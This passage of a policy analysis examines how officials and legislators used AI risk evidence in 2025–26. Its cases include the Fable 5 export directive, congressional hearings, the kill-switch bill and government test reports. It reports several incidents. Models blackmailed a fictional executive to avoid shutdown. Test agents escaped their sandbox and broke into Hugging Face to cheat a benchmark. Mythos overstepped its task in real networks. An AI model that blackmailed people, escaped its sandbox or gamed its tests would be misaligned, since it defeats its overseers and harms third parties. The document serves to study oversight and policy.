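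Secretary Lutnick's announcement went further than CAISI's reported view. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes him as writing on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" suggests that an authority has checked a product against a standard and found it safe enough to sell, as the Food and Drug Administration does with a drug. The United States had no such standard for AI models and no procedure for applying one. The president's order, issued four weeks earlier, expressly avoided creating a compulsory one.

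Lutnick's legal action was narrower. The 30 June decision withdrew the licence requirement based on the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Lutnick's post in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion is the export-control term for goods reaching people who should not have them. A finding that this risk is acceptable doesn't cover whether the model gives bad medical advice, deceives its users or helps an American criminal. A hospital manager or a foreign minister who read that Washington had approved Fable 5 could easily assume that the approval covered those risks too.

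The publicly known technical changes were also small for a word as strong as "approve". Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic blocked one bypass, which it considered minor, and made promises about future cooperation. Those promises may matter more than the new classifier, but they concern future conduct, so nobody could have tested them by 30 June. Unless the government holds unreleased test results, the reassurance was premature.

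### Whether one demonstration caused the decision

The timing suggests that Amazon's finding prompted the directive. Jassy described it to Bessent on Thursday, and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday. Sacks and the official who spoke to Fox Business both gave the bypass as the reason, and Anthropic believed the same.

The bypass does not explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic gave its partners that model with the hacking safeguards already lifted, so they didn't need a jailbreak. If the government had been worried only about the safeguards on Fable 5, it could have restricted Fable 5 alone. A better explanation is that it was concerned about who had access to Mythos, though it may have included Mythos 5 simply because the two share the same underlying model.

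Officials had several reasons for that concern. In April, unauthorized users accessed Mythos through an outside vendor, according to a Bloomberg report that TheWrap cites. Anthropic later showed the government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, to which it wanted to give access, and the administration approved it. The company then disclosed that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked, but the episode had damaged trust. One of Albergotti's sources said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass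 and the controls.

The NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post story that Herrera and Nolan summarize. If so, the agency's case could not have depended on Amazon's finding. The Post relied on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that the paper is owned by Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman. Because the story makes Amazon's tip look less decisive, his ownership is a reason to treat it with care, but it is not evidence that the Post got the story wrong.

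There is less evidence that the Pentagon dispute played a part. Sacks denied it outright. Herrera and Nolan describe growing animosity towards Anthropic among the president's technology advisers, which could have made officials less patient with the company's explanations. But the administration had spent April and May working with Anthropic on Mythos, and parts of the government wanted more access to its models. No published document links the directive to the dispute.

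Kessler told the House committee, "It wasn't based on a phone call," but would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. The evaluation Kessler described does not rule out a role for the call. Officials may have already concluded from months of evidence that the spread of Mythos was dangerous, then acted when Jassy's warning gave them an immediate reason. An independent evaluation of the bypass itself is less plausible, because only about a day passed between the call to Bessent and the letter. Most likely, the demonstration determined when the government acted and gave it a public reason, while worries about access determined how far the restrictions went.

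Officials would then have treated a small result as confirmation of a much larger fear. That fear may have been justified, but Anthropic spent its effort answering the finding about Fable 5, and the government would have learned nothing about who was using Mythos from a fix to the bypass.

The decision soon affected other developers. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because the government had asked for a staggered release, reportedly over similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI complied but did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default". In July Kessler warned that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the president's order. Sacks had objected to the May draft because a voluntary scheme might become compulsory in practice, but he defended the Fable 5 directive, which made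 that outcome much more likely.

### Who else gets to speak

Experts who disagreed with the directive were heard mostly after it took effect. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected publicly that it was hampering defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls extending export controls to AI models in this way unprecedented. Kessler confirmed that such letters need no formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The procedure therefore bypassed some officials who might have asked for better evidence.

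Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, tried to get that evidence on 18 June. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked Lutnick to explain the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision and to name who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, and whether the department had held every model to the same standard. Anthropic's retest of eight models gives the company's partial answer. The same questions would have been just as useful to Bessent on 11 June, and another security expert on the call could have asked them quickly.

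The government had reason to act before it had a full answer. If the bypass had opened up everything Mythos could do, each day online would have given attackers another chance to use it. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, officials facing an AI security scare would have to improvise under pressure and would probably overreach. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, thought this had happened and blamed the lack of any reliable way to measure the risk. A temporary limit on the specific function, with a deadline for independent testing, might have given the government time with less disruption, though Anthropic would have had to build it within hours.

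In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a briefing on AI with speakers from outside the labs. Such speakers have no model to sell and can question a company's claims more freely than its staff can. But they rarely have access to a lab's logs or unreleased models, so they may have to rely on the evidence that labs choose to publish. They may also agree with one another, leaving the audience without an opposing view. If a lab's engineers and an informed critic attended the same briefing, officials would have both the data and someone to challenge it, provided the lab let the critic see the evidence.

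## Hearings, written evidence and bills

A legislative hearing, unlike most private briefings, leaves a public record that outside experts can read and correct. But the corrections tend to come after members have drawn their conclusions. Senator Warner made the remark about Mythos and classified systems at a hearing, and the official who disputed it did so 12 days later.

### How committees take evidence

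In the US Congress, the majority party on a committee picks most of the witnesses, and the minority usually gets to invite at least one. British parliamentary committees publish calls for written evidence, which anyone can answer. A committee that publishes a submission has accepted it as relevant to the inquiry but has not necessarily checked whether it is true.

Legislators have little time to check evidence during a hearing. On 25 July 2023, a Senate subcommittee questioned three witnesses about AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), each senator had seven minutes per round for both questions and answers. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, had got off a plane less than an hour before. The witnesses testified under oath, which deters lying but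 doesn't prevent honest mistakes. All three wanted strict regulation and warned of severe risks, so none of them had much reason to challenge the others' evidence.

Members sometimes give demonstrations of their own. Blumenthal had opened the previous hearing with an AI copy of his voice reading a text by ChatGPT, and recalled in July that it had "mesmerized and deeply frightened" many people. The recording was good evidence that software could imitate a senator, but it provided no evidence about the machines that create viruses, which Blumenthal turned to next. The subcommittee depended on its witnesses for that.

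### Amodei's testimony on biological weapons

Amodei told the senators that Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI tools could already fill in some of these steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He said that extrapolating from those tools suggested a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

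Amodei carefully hedged the first part of this, a finding about the models of 2023. But Anthropic had not published the study, so the senators had no figures, no description of the tasks and no comparison with people who used other tools. Amodei added that the company had briefed a number of US officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting", but their reaction does not show that the study was sound. Those officials may well have included the ones who saw Rocco Casagrande's test tubes that spring.

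Blumenthal shortened the forecast's timeline and broadened its scope. In the opening statement, the senator said that "a number of you" had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that they might be closer. Later Blumenthal told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", and described an AI that could develop a pandemic virus or poison Washington's water supply on its own. Amodei's study was about people misusing AI, not AI acting alone.

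The witnesses gently corrected the chair's summary. Amodei replied that truly autonomous models were further off than the biological risks, though perhaps not by much. Bengio said they could take a few years or a couple of decades. Quoting only the summary would wrongly suggest that the panel made a unanimous forecast.

The four senators who spoke in the first round asked about elections, Google's stake in Anthropic, telephone scams and Spotify playlists, but not about the study. In the second round, Senator Josh Hawley took up Amodei's advice to secure the supply of AI chips and asked what would happen if China invaded Taiwan. Amodei had also asked for funding for measurement research, warning that without it any regulation would be "a rubber stamp". A natural next question would have been how Anthropic had measured the risk it was warning about.

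Amodei's forecast period of two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. By August 2025, four leading labs, including Anthropic, accepted that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. This doesn't establish that the forecast was right, because Amodei predicted that models would supply everything an attacker lacked, and the labs had only failed to rule out some help. The timing was about right for a weaker claim, that labs would no longer be able to rule out the danger. Even a correct forecast wouldn't show that the 2023 study was sound, since a company can extrapolate correctly from a poor test.

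### The claim that AI was no longer a black box

The clearest case of false reassurance in written evidence came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and later campaigned against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. In 2023 the firm wrote to President Biden about AI policy, and it then sent evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Both documents addressed the common argument that AI needs safety rules because models are black boxes. Developers can see the billions of numbers inside a model but mostly can't tell from them why it gives a particular answer.

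Andreessen Horowitz wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models, but did not say which advancements. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, collects the responses. Yudkowsky and Soares think advanced AI could kill everyone and have an obvious stake in the argument, but they quote lab researchers who were just as blunt. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, wrote that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was not "within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation".

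If the claim had been true, regulators could have read a model's reasoning directly and would have had much less need for the tests this reference describes, which have problems with sampling and test awareness. An official who believed the claim would have had good reason to drop many proposed precautions.

Such a claim exaggerates real progress. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a later demonstration, from December 2024, by the research lab Transluce. Chatbots at the time often answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. The researchers examined which parts of a small model became active when it made this mistake, and found some associated with the September 11 attacks, with dates and with Bible verses, where 9:11 does come after 9:9. When they suppressed those parts, the model answered correctly. The result was impressive, but it came a year after the letter and explained only one arithmetic error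 in one small model.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who had also made the claim at a bipartisan Senate forum, later acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the sentence "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue." Yann LeCun (then head of AI research at Meta), the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others also signed.

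Carmack's explanation is a reason for officials to be careful with lists of signatures. He, at least, had endorsed the statement's general position without checking the details, but a reader could take his and LeCun's signatures to mean that it was their considered view on every technical point. A committee clerk could have found the error by asking any signatory which advancement the sentence referred to.

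As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has written to either government to correct the record. The Lords committee published its report in February 2024. The admissions don't show that its members believed the claim, and a submission doesn't harm an inquiry if everyone ignores it. But the sentence can still be quoted as "evidence to Parliament", which sounds as though Parliament had vouched for it.

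### The blackmail experiment in Congress

In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model sometimes resorted to blackmail in a staged test. The next month, Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. In the main scenario, a model managing email for an invented company read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers recorded how often the model threatened to reveal the affair.

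When the model's assigned goal also conflicted with the company's new direction, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These rates come from one scenario, which the researchers built to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. Anthropic wrote that the emails put an unnatural amount of important information side by side, and that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

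In a version of the experiment that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This is some evidence that the model wasn't only playing along with an obvious fiction. But officials can't use these rates to estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in an actual office, where such a situation hardly ever arises.

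The experiment came up in Congress within days, at a June 2025 House hearing on competition with China. Representative Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about the test in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the exchange from the video in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Dunn asked whether he should worry about AI using his bank details against him. Clark said no, because Anthropic publishes such research, and added that there should be more of it and that Chinese models also needed close study.

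Dunn correctly described the event as a test, but then leapt from an invented executive to a real congressman when asking about bank details. Clark's reply was also poorly connected to the evidence, because publishing a study helps others look for the problem but doesn't stop a model from blackmailing anyone. Mowshowitz agreed that Dunn had no need to worry yet, but thought Clark had not explained why. Clark could have given a better answer by citing the experiment's caveats that the researchers had left the model few options and that nobody had seen the behaviour outside a test.

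Dunn next asked about research on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a certain signal triggers different behavior. Clark said that testing for this would probably take about a month. Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better, but thank you for your answer." That was a sensible response to a reassurance given without evidence, but House members usually get five minutes each, which seldom leaves time to pursue such doubts.

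Clark had raised the blackmail findings himself in an opening statement that called for more federal testing of models and tighter export controls. Advocates have since used similar experiments to support legislation. In July 2026 a representative of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, endorsed a House bill on the grounds that models had "tried to disable their own oversight" and copy themselves to other servers. The representative specified that this happened "in controlled testing", but gave no rates and did not say what instructions the models had received.

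### Good and poor questions

In a live comparison at the same 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed Claude refusing to write a blog post promoting eating disorders and the Chinese model DeepSeek agreeing to write it. Clark then agreed that DeepSeek took no safety measures beyond those the Chinese Communist Party required. The comparison proved that DeepSeek would comply with that request, but one prompt can't establish what a company does about safety in general. Clark, who confirmed the broader conclusion, worked for a competitor.

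Krishnamoorthi also put it to Clark that Claude could read a year of someone's diary and accurately guess what they had left out, asking "isn't that right?" Clark said that it was sometimes accurate. A leading question like this invites a witness to present an occasional success as a reliable ability, and Clark avoided doing so only by saying "sometimes". Krishnamoorthi would have learned more by asking how often the guesses were right and who had checked them.

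Other members did better. Representative Nathaniel Moran pointed out that AI systems in effect write their own rules during training, and asked what would happen if they began doing their own research and development. Representative Zach Nunn asked whether the United States was ready for a cyberattack accelerated by AI. Mowshowitz notes that the witness Thomas Mahnken didn't answer the question and instead worried that China might overestimate its own AI and start a war. Representative Jill Tokuda raised superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but only after two other questions, and left no time for a reply.

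The most precise questions of 2026 came in letters, such as the one four House members sent to Commerce Secretary Lutnick about Fable 5. Staff and outside experts can help word a letter, and it is easier to see which questions the recipient didn't answer than in a hearing, where a witness can use up the time or promise to follow up later.

Two more letters followed in September, about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. He was asking for evidence that experts could examine. Hawley opened an investigation into the breach "and other incidents of AI models going rogue". He assumed an explanation for the incidents by describing them this way before investigating them,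 though he did ask for the details.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The breach began in a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also cut the test computers off from the internet, except for an internal server that supplied software packages.

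The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks used flaws in the package server to reach the internet and leave one another messages, neither of which they were supposed to be able to do. Of the tasks they discussed in these messages, 93% were among the 198. The agents worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and between 10 and 13 July they used exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into its systems.

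The agents were cheating on a test. Most already had the hidden answers but believed, from reading about ExploitGym online, that the grading program would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents' further days of attacks on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and data that the public uses. It did not yet know whose agents were involved, and wondered whether someone had jailbroken a commercial model or used an open-weight model without restrictions. Neither explanation was correct, but a policymaker who read only this first account could have concluded that the problem was criminals with jailbreaks, or freely downloadable models.

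Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. The August account added that the prototype had driven most of the attack, but that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had also repeated part of it and copied some private test data.

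OpenAI's first account also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, after which the company began to stop the tests. But an internal team had already noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed the package server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

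### Whether the kill-switch bill fits the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure and a month before its full account. Their announcement, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), said GPT-5.6 Sol "went rogue, escaped its testing sandbox, and hacked its way into Hugging Face". It did not mention the unreleased model, which OpenAI had disclosed, or the reduced safeguards. It also cited Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

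The sponsors concluded that the danger of advanced models was "no longer theoretical", and the breach supports this. OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that the agents had taken dangerous actions no human directed. The sponsors also concluded that developers need a legal duty to keep a working off switch. That may be a good idea, but the breach is weak evidence for it, because OpenAI was able to stop the tests, although it took weeks to realize that it should.

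Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would require large developers to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the department could order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The posted text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), recognizes four kinds of incident:

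- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a model's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal its developer did not intend.

The agents' attack on Hugging Face looks like loss of control, but it began in a structured test, and the bill counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

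DHS could counter that the test ended where the break-in began, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live servers were outside any environment OpenAI controlled. The phrase "other structured testing" weakens this argument, because the bill does not define it or limit it to controlled environments. A company could take the question to court, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime unless the court intervened.

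The bill's definition of a covered company is a second obstacle. A company must offer the technology to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the research prototype, so it earned nothing. If "such technology" means each model separately, the definition would exclude even a very popular product until the year after its launch. OpenAI easily qualifies if the phrase means all of a company's large models together. DHS could settle this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered technology. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the government would also set rules for which incidents count, but the posted text doesn't explicitly give DHS the power to change the definition of an incident.

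The bill also fits the Fable 5 case poorly. Amazon's researchers got past the model's safeguards, but the model did not resist a shutdown, hide from monitoring or pursue a goal of its own, and nobody reported any damage.

| Question | Hugging Face breach | Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Was it one of the four kinds of incident? | Probably, as loss of control | Apparently not |
| Did it happen outside structured testing? | It began inside a test; what followed is open to argument | Amazon's researchers found it while testing |
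| Did the model itself earn $500 million in the previous year? | No, for the unreleased model that did most of the hacking | No, since it had only just launched |
| Could the developer already switch the model off? | Yes; OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July | Yes; Anthropic took it offline within hours of the order |

The mismatch arose because Lieu and Moran wrote their bill, which is about models on the market, before the breach became public. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. (The article's headline is wrong, since the sponsors introduced the bill after the breach.) News of the breach then seemed to prove the sponsors' point. The error is more in their claim that the bill addresses the breach than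 in the bill itself.

A less prominent clause comes closer to addressing the actual failure. It would give developers 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If the clause covered tests and the 15 days had started with the alarm of 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents began running code on Hugging Face's servers. If the period had started in late May, when staff first saw agents on the internet, DHS would have received the report by mid-June. DHS might not have understood the warning any better than OpenAI did, but a duty to report might have brought the sighting to the attention of OpenAI's leaders.

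There is still a case for the switch. By 19 July the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters, and agents with that much control might one day be able to interfere with an attempt to stop them. A company that can shut down its models today could lose that ability without noticing, and the bill would have the government set standards for shutdown. Russell proposed a similar kill switch to the Senate in 2023, which companies would have to use if their systems "break into other computers or replicate themselves". The Hugging Face breach fits that condition almost exactly, and Russell mentioned no exemption for tests.

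Other bills from the same months match the event more closely in some respects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposal for overseeing the most advanced models, lists loss of control as a critical safety incident without excluding tests. Its only exception is for a model that deceives its developer during an evaluation designed to bring out deception. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes a September proposal by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler for agent security standards, which at least starts from the right problem. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further and announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules. Sanders argued that the heads of the big AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology "and that it is escaping their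 control". Their admitted lack of understanding is well documented and contradicts what Andreessen Horowitz told the Lords, but the claim about escaping control generalizes from a few incidents to the whole technology.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the kill-switch bill was still in committee in late November and that the breach had begun inside a test with an unreleased model. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress met in January. To cover the event its sponsors cite, the bill would need to include models that companies use only internally and specify that an exercise no longer counts as a test once the model reaches someone else's computers.

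## Government institutes' test reports and outside reviews

Legislators who don't want to rely on a lab's account of its own model can turn to a government testing institute or to an outside reviewer such as METR. These organizations have no model to sell, and they often see evidence that the lab keeps from the public. But each report covers a few tests run under agreed conditions, and officials can overgeneralize from it as easily as from a lab's system card.

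### How the institutes test models

UK AISI and CAISI test the models that labs agree to share with them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI, which had early access, published its results within about a week. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the institute could compare Mythos directly with earlier models because it had used the same hacking tests since 2023.

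These tests measure what a model can do within a fixed budget. In its longest exercises, UK AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was still improving as it approached that limit, and that the institute expected it to improve further with a larger budget. An attacker who paid for more tokens might therefore accomplish more with Mythos than the testers did.

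The model an institute tests may also differ from the one customers use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested Mythos 5 with the hacking safeguards Anthropic puts on public models, such as Fable 5, turned off.

Sometimes a model is too capable for a test to measure its limits. Before Mythos 5 was released, METR tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR (2026) wrote that it could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

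Politicians influence what the institutes test and publish. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The news summaries on CAISI's website cover DeepSeek and Z.ai, so officials who rely on them will learn a lot about the weaknesses of Chinese models, but will learn about American models mainly where CAISI used them for comparison.

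A test can also do harm. In one UK AISI exercise, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had given it internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task and took actions that affected real people and organizations. UK AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October the institute could resume most testing, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access.

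In that update, the institute wrote that agents had misused their access in "a small number of runs". The number was nine out of 43, about a fifth, and someone who read only the update would probably guess a much lower rate. Government testers, like labs, can leave out the number of trials. The new internet controls may also make the tests less realistic, because a model without an attacker's usual tools could do worse in a test than in an attack.

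### When labs cite government tests

Anthropic's June 2026 statement on Fable 5 listed the US government and UK AISI among the testers who had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model. A reader could easily infer that both governments were satisfied, though Anthropic did not claim that either had approved Fable 5. The total also does not show how much testing each group did, and UK AISI had run only a brief initial test.

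Anthropic publicly reported, in its own words, that CAISI had praised Fable 5's safeguards. That comes closer to an endorsement, but the praise was for the safeguards, not the model as a whole. An official who sees a government institute named in a launch post needs to find out what the institute concluded and whether it could have stopped the release. UK AISI has no legal power over the labs, so it could not have stopped one.

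Testing shortly before launch can also come too late. In October the AI Security Institute warned that risks now emerge earlier, while labs are still developing their models. The OpenAI prototype that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face is an extreme example. OpenAI never meant to release it, so pre-launch testing would not have covered it.

### The DeepSeek evaluation and "foreign AI"

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three of the company's models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. The table lists the main findings in the press release, along with omitted details that a reader would need to interpret them.

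| Comparison | Finding | Missing from the press release |
|---|---|---|
| General performance | The best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark | Scores on each benchmark |
| Software engineering and hacking | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks | Whether this means percentage points |
| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | The cost of the other US models |
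| Hijacking, in which malicious instructions divert an agent from its task | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as US frontier models | The rates behind the ratio |
| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US models | Results for more than one jailbreaking technique |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones | How many there were |
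| Downloads | Up nearly 1,000% since January 2025 | The starting level |

In the same release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The evidence supports at least the claim that the best American model was ahead in late 2025. Lutnick went on to say that DeepSeek's weakness shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had concluded that DeepSeek's shortcomings in security and censorship "may pose a risk". Lutnick dropped the "may" and extended the warning to all foreign AI, although CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company and none from other Chinese developers or from allied countries such as Canada and France.

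A narrower warning is defensible. CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model for both security comparisons, so its other models presumably did worse. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. On this evidence, a business choosing a model to handle its email would have good reason to avoid DeepSeek, at least until it knew the actual hijacking rates. If US models obeyed 1% of the malicious instructions, the DeepSeek agents obeyed about 12%, but if US models obeyed 0.1%, the DeepSeek agents obeyed only about 1%.

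Lutnick could also argue that a country shouldn't depend on a rival for important technology. Many officials would agree, but that argument would apply equally to a Chinese model that passed every test. CAISI's results therefore neither support nor weaken it, and presenting them as proof makes a political judgement look like a test finding.

The jailbreaking figures can also mislead because they compare the models' responses to one common technique. A jailbreak designed for an American model could raise that model's compliance rate far above 8%. DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, one of the American models in the comparison, can be downloaded by anyone and retrained to stop refusing. Someone determined to misuse them would hardly need a jailbreak.

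At least one press report was more careful than Secretary Lutnick, who had warned about "foreign AI". *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) applied his warning only to DeepSeek's models. But the article also made an error, or at least a claim that the press release doesn't support, when it described DeepSeek as slower than some American rivals. The release compares cost and performance but not speed.

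CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 gives mixed support for the description "trailing far behind". On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering, NIST reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 92%.

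Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, so the private test is probably the better guide to how far behind DeepSeek is. The two software tests may also involve different tasks, which would explain part of the gap. But officials can accurately cite the same government evaluation either to show American dominance, using PortBench, or to warn that China is catching up, using SWE-Bench Verified.

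### What UK AISI found about Mythos

UK AISI used two kinds of test to measure how well Mythos Preview could hack. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. These challenges test individual skills, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines.

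To test longer attacks, the institute built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial site with equipment that controls physical processes. It got stuck on the site's ordinary computer systems, so UK AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show that Mythos was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

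UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. The simulations had no active defenders, lacked common security tools and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. The tests set a minimum for the model's abilities, which officials shouldn't treat as a maximum. They are also poor evidence of whether Mythos could attack a central bank or a power company, which may have a security team watching its network.

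Readers drew different conclusions from this report. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, wrote that it supported Anthropic's claims that Mythos was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. The journalist Tom Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether Mythos was the fundamental threat that Anthropic claimed. They were mostly answering different questions, Willison about the model's skill and Quinn about the danger to defended systems. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* covered both, with "weakly defended" in the headline and the lack of defenders among its key points.

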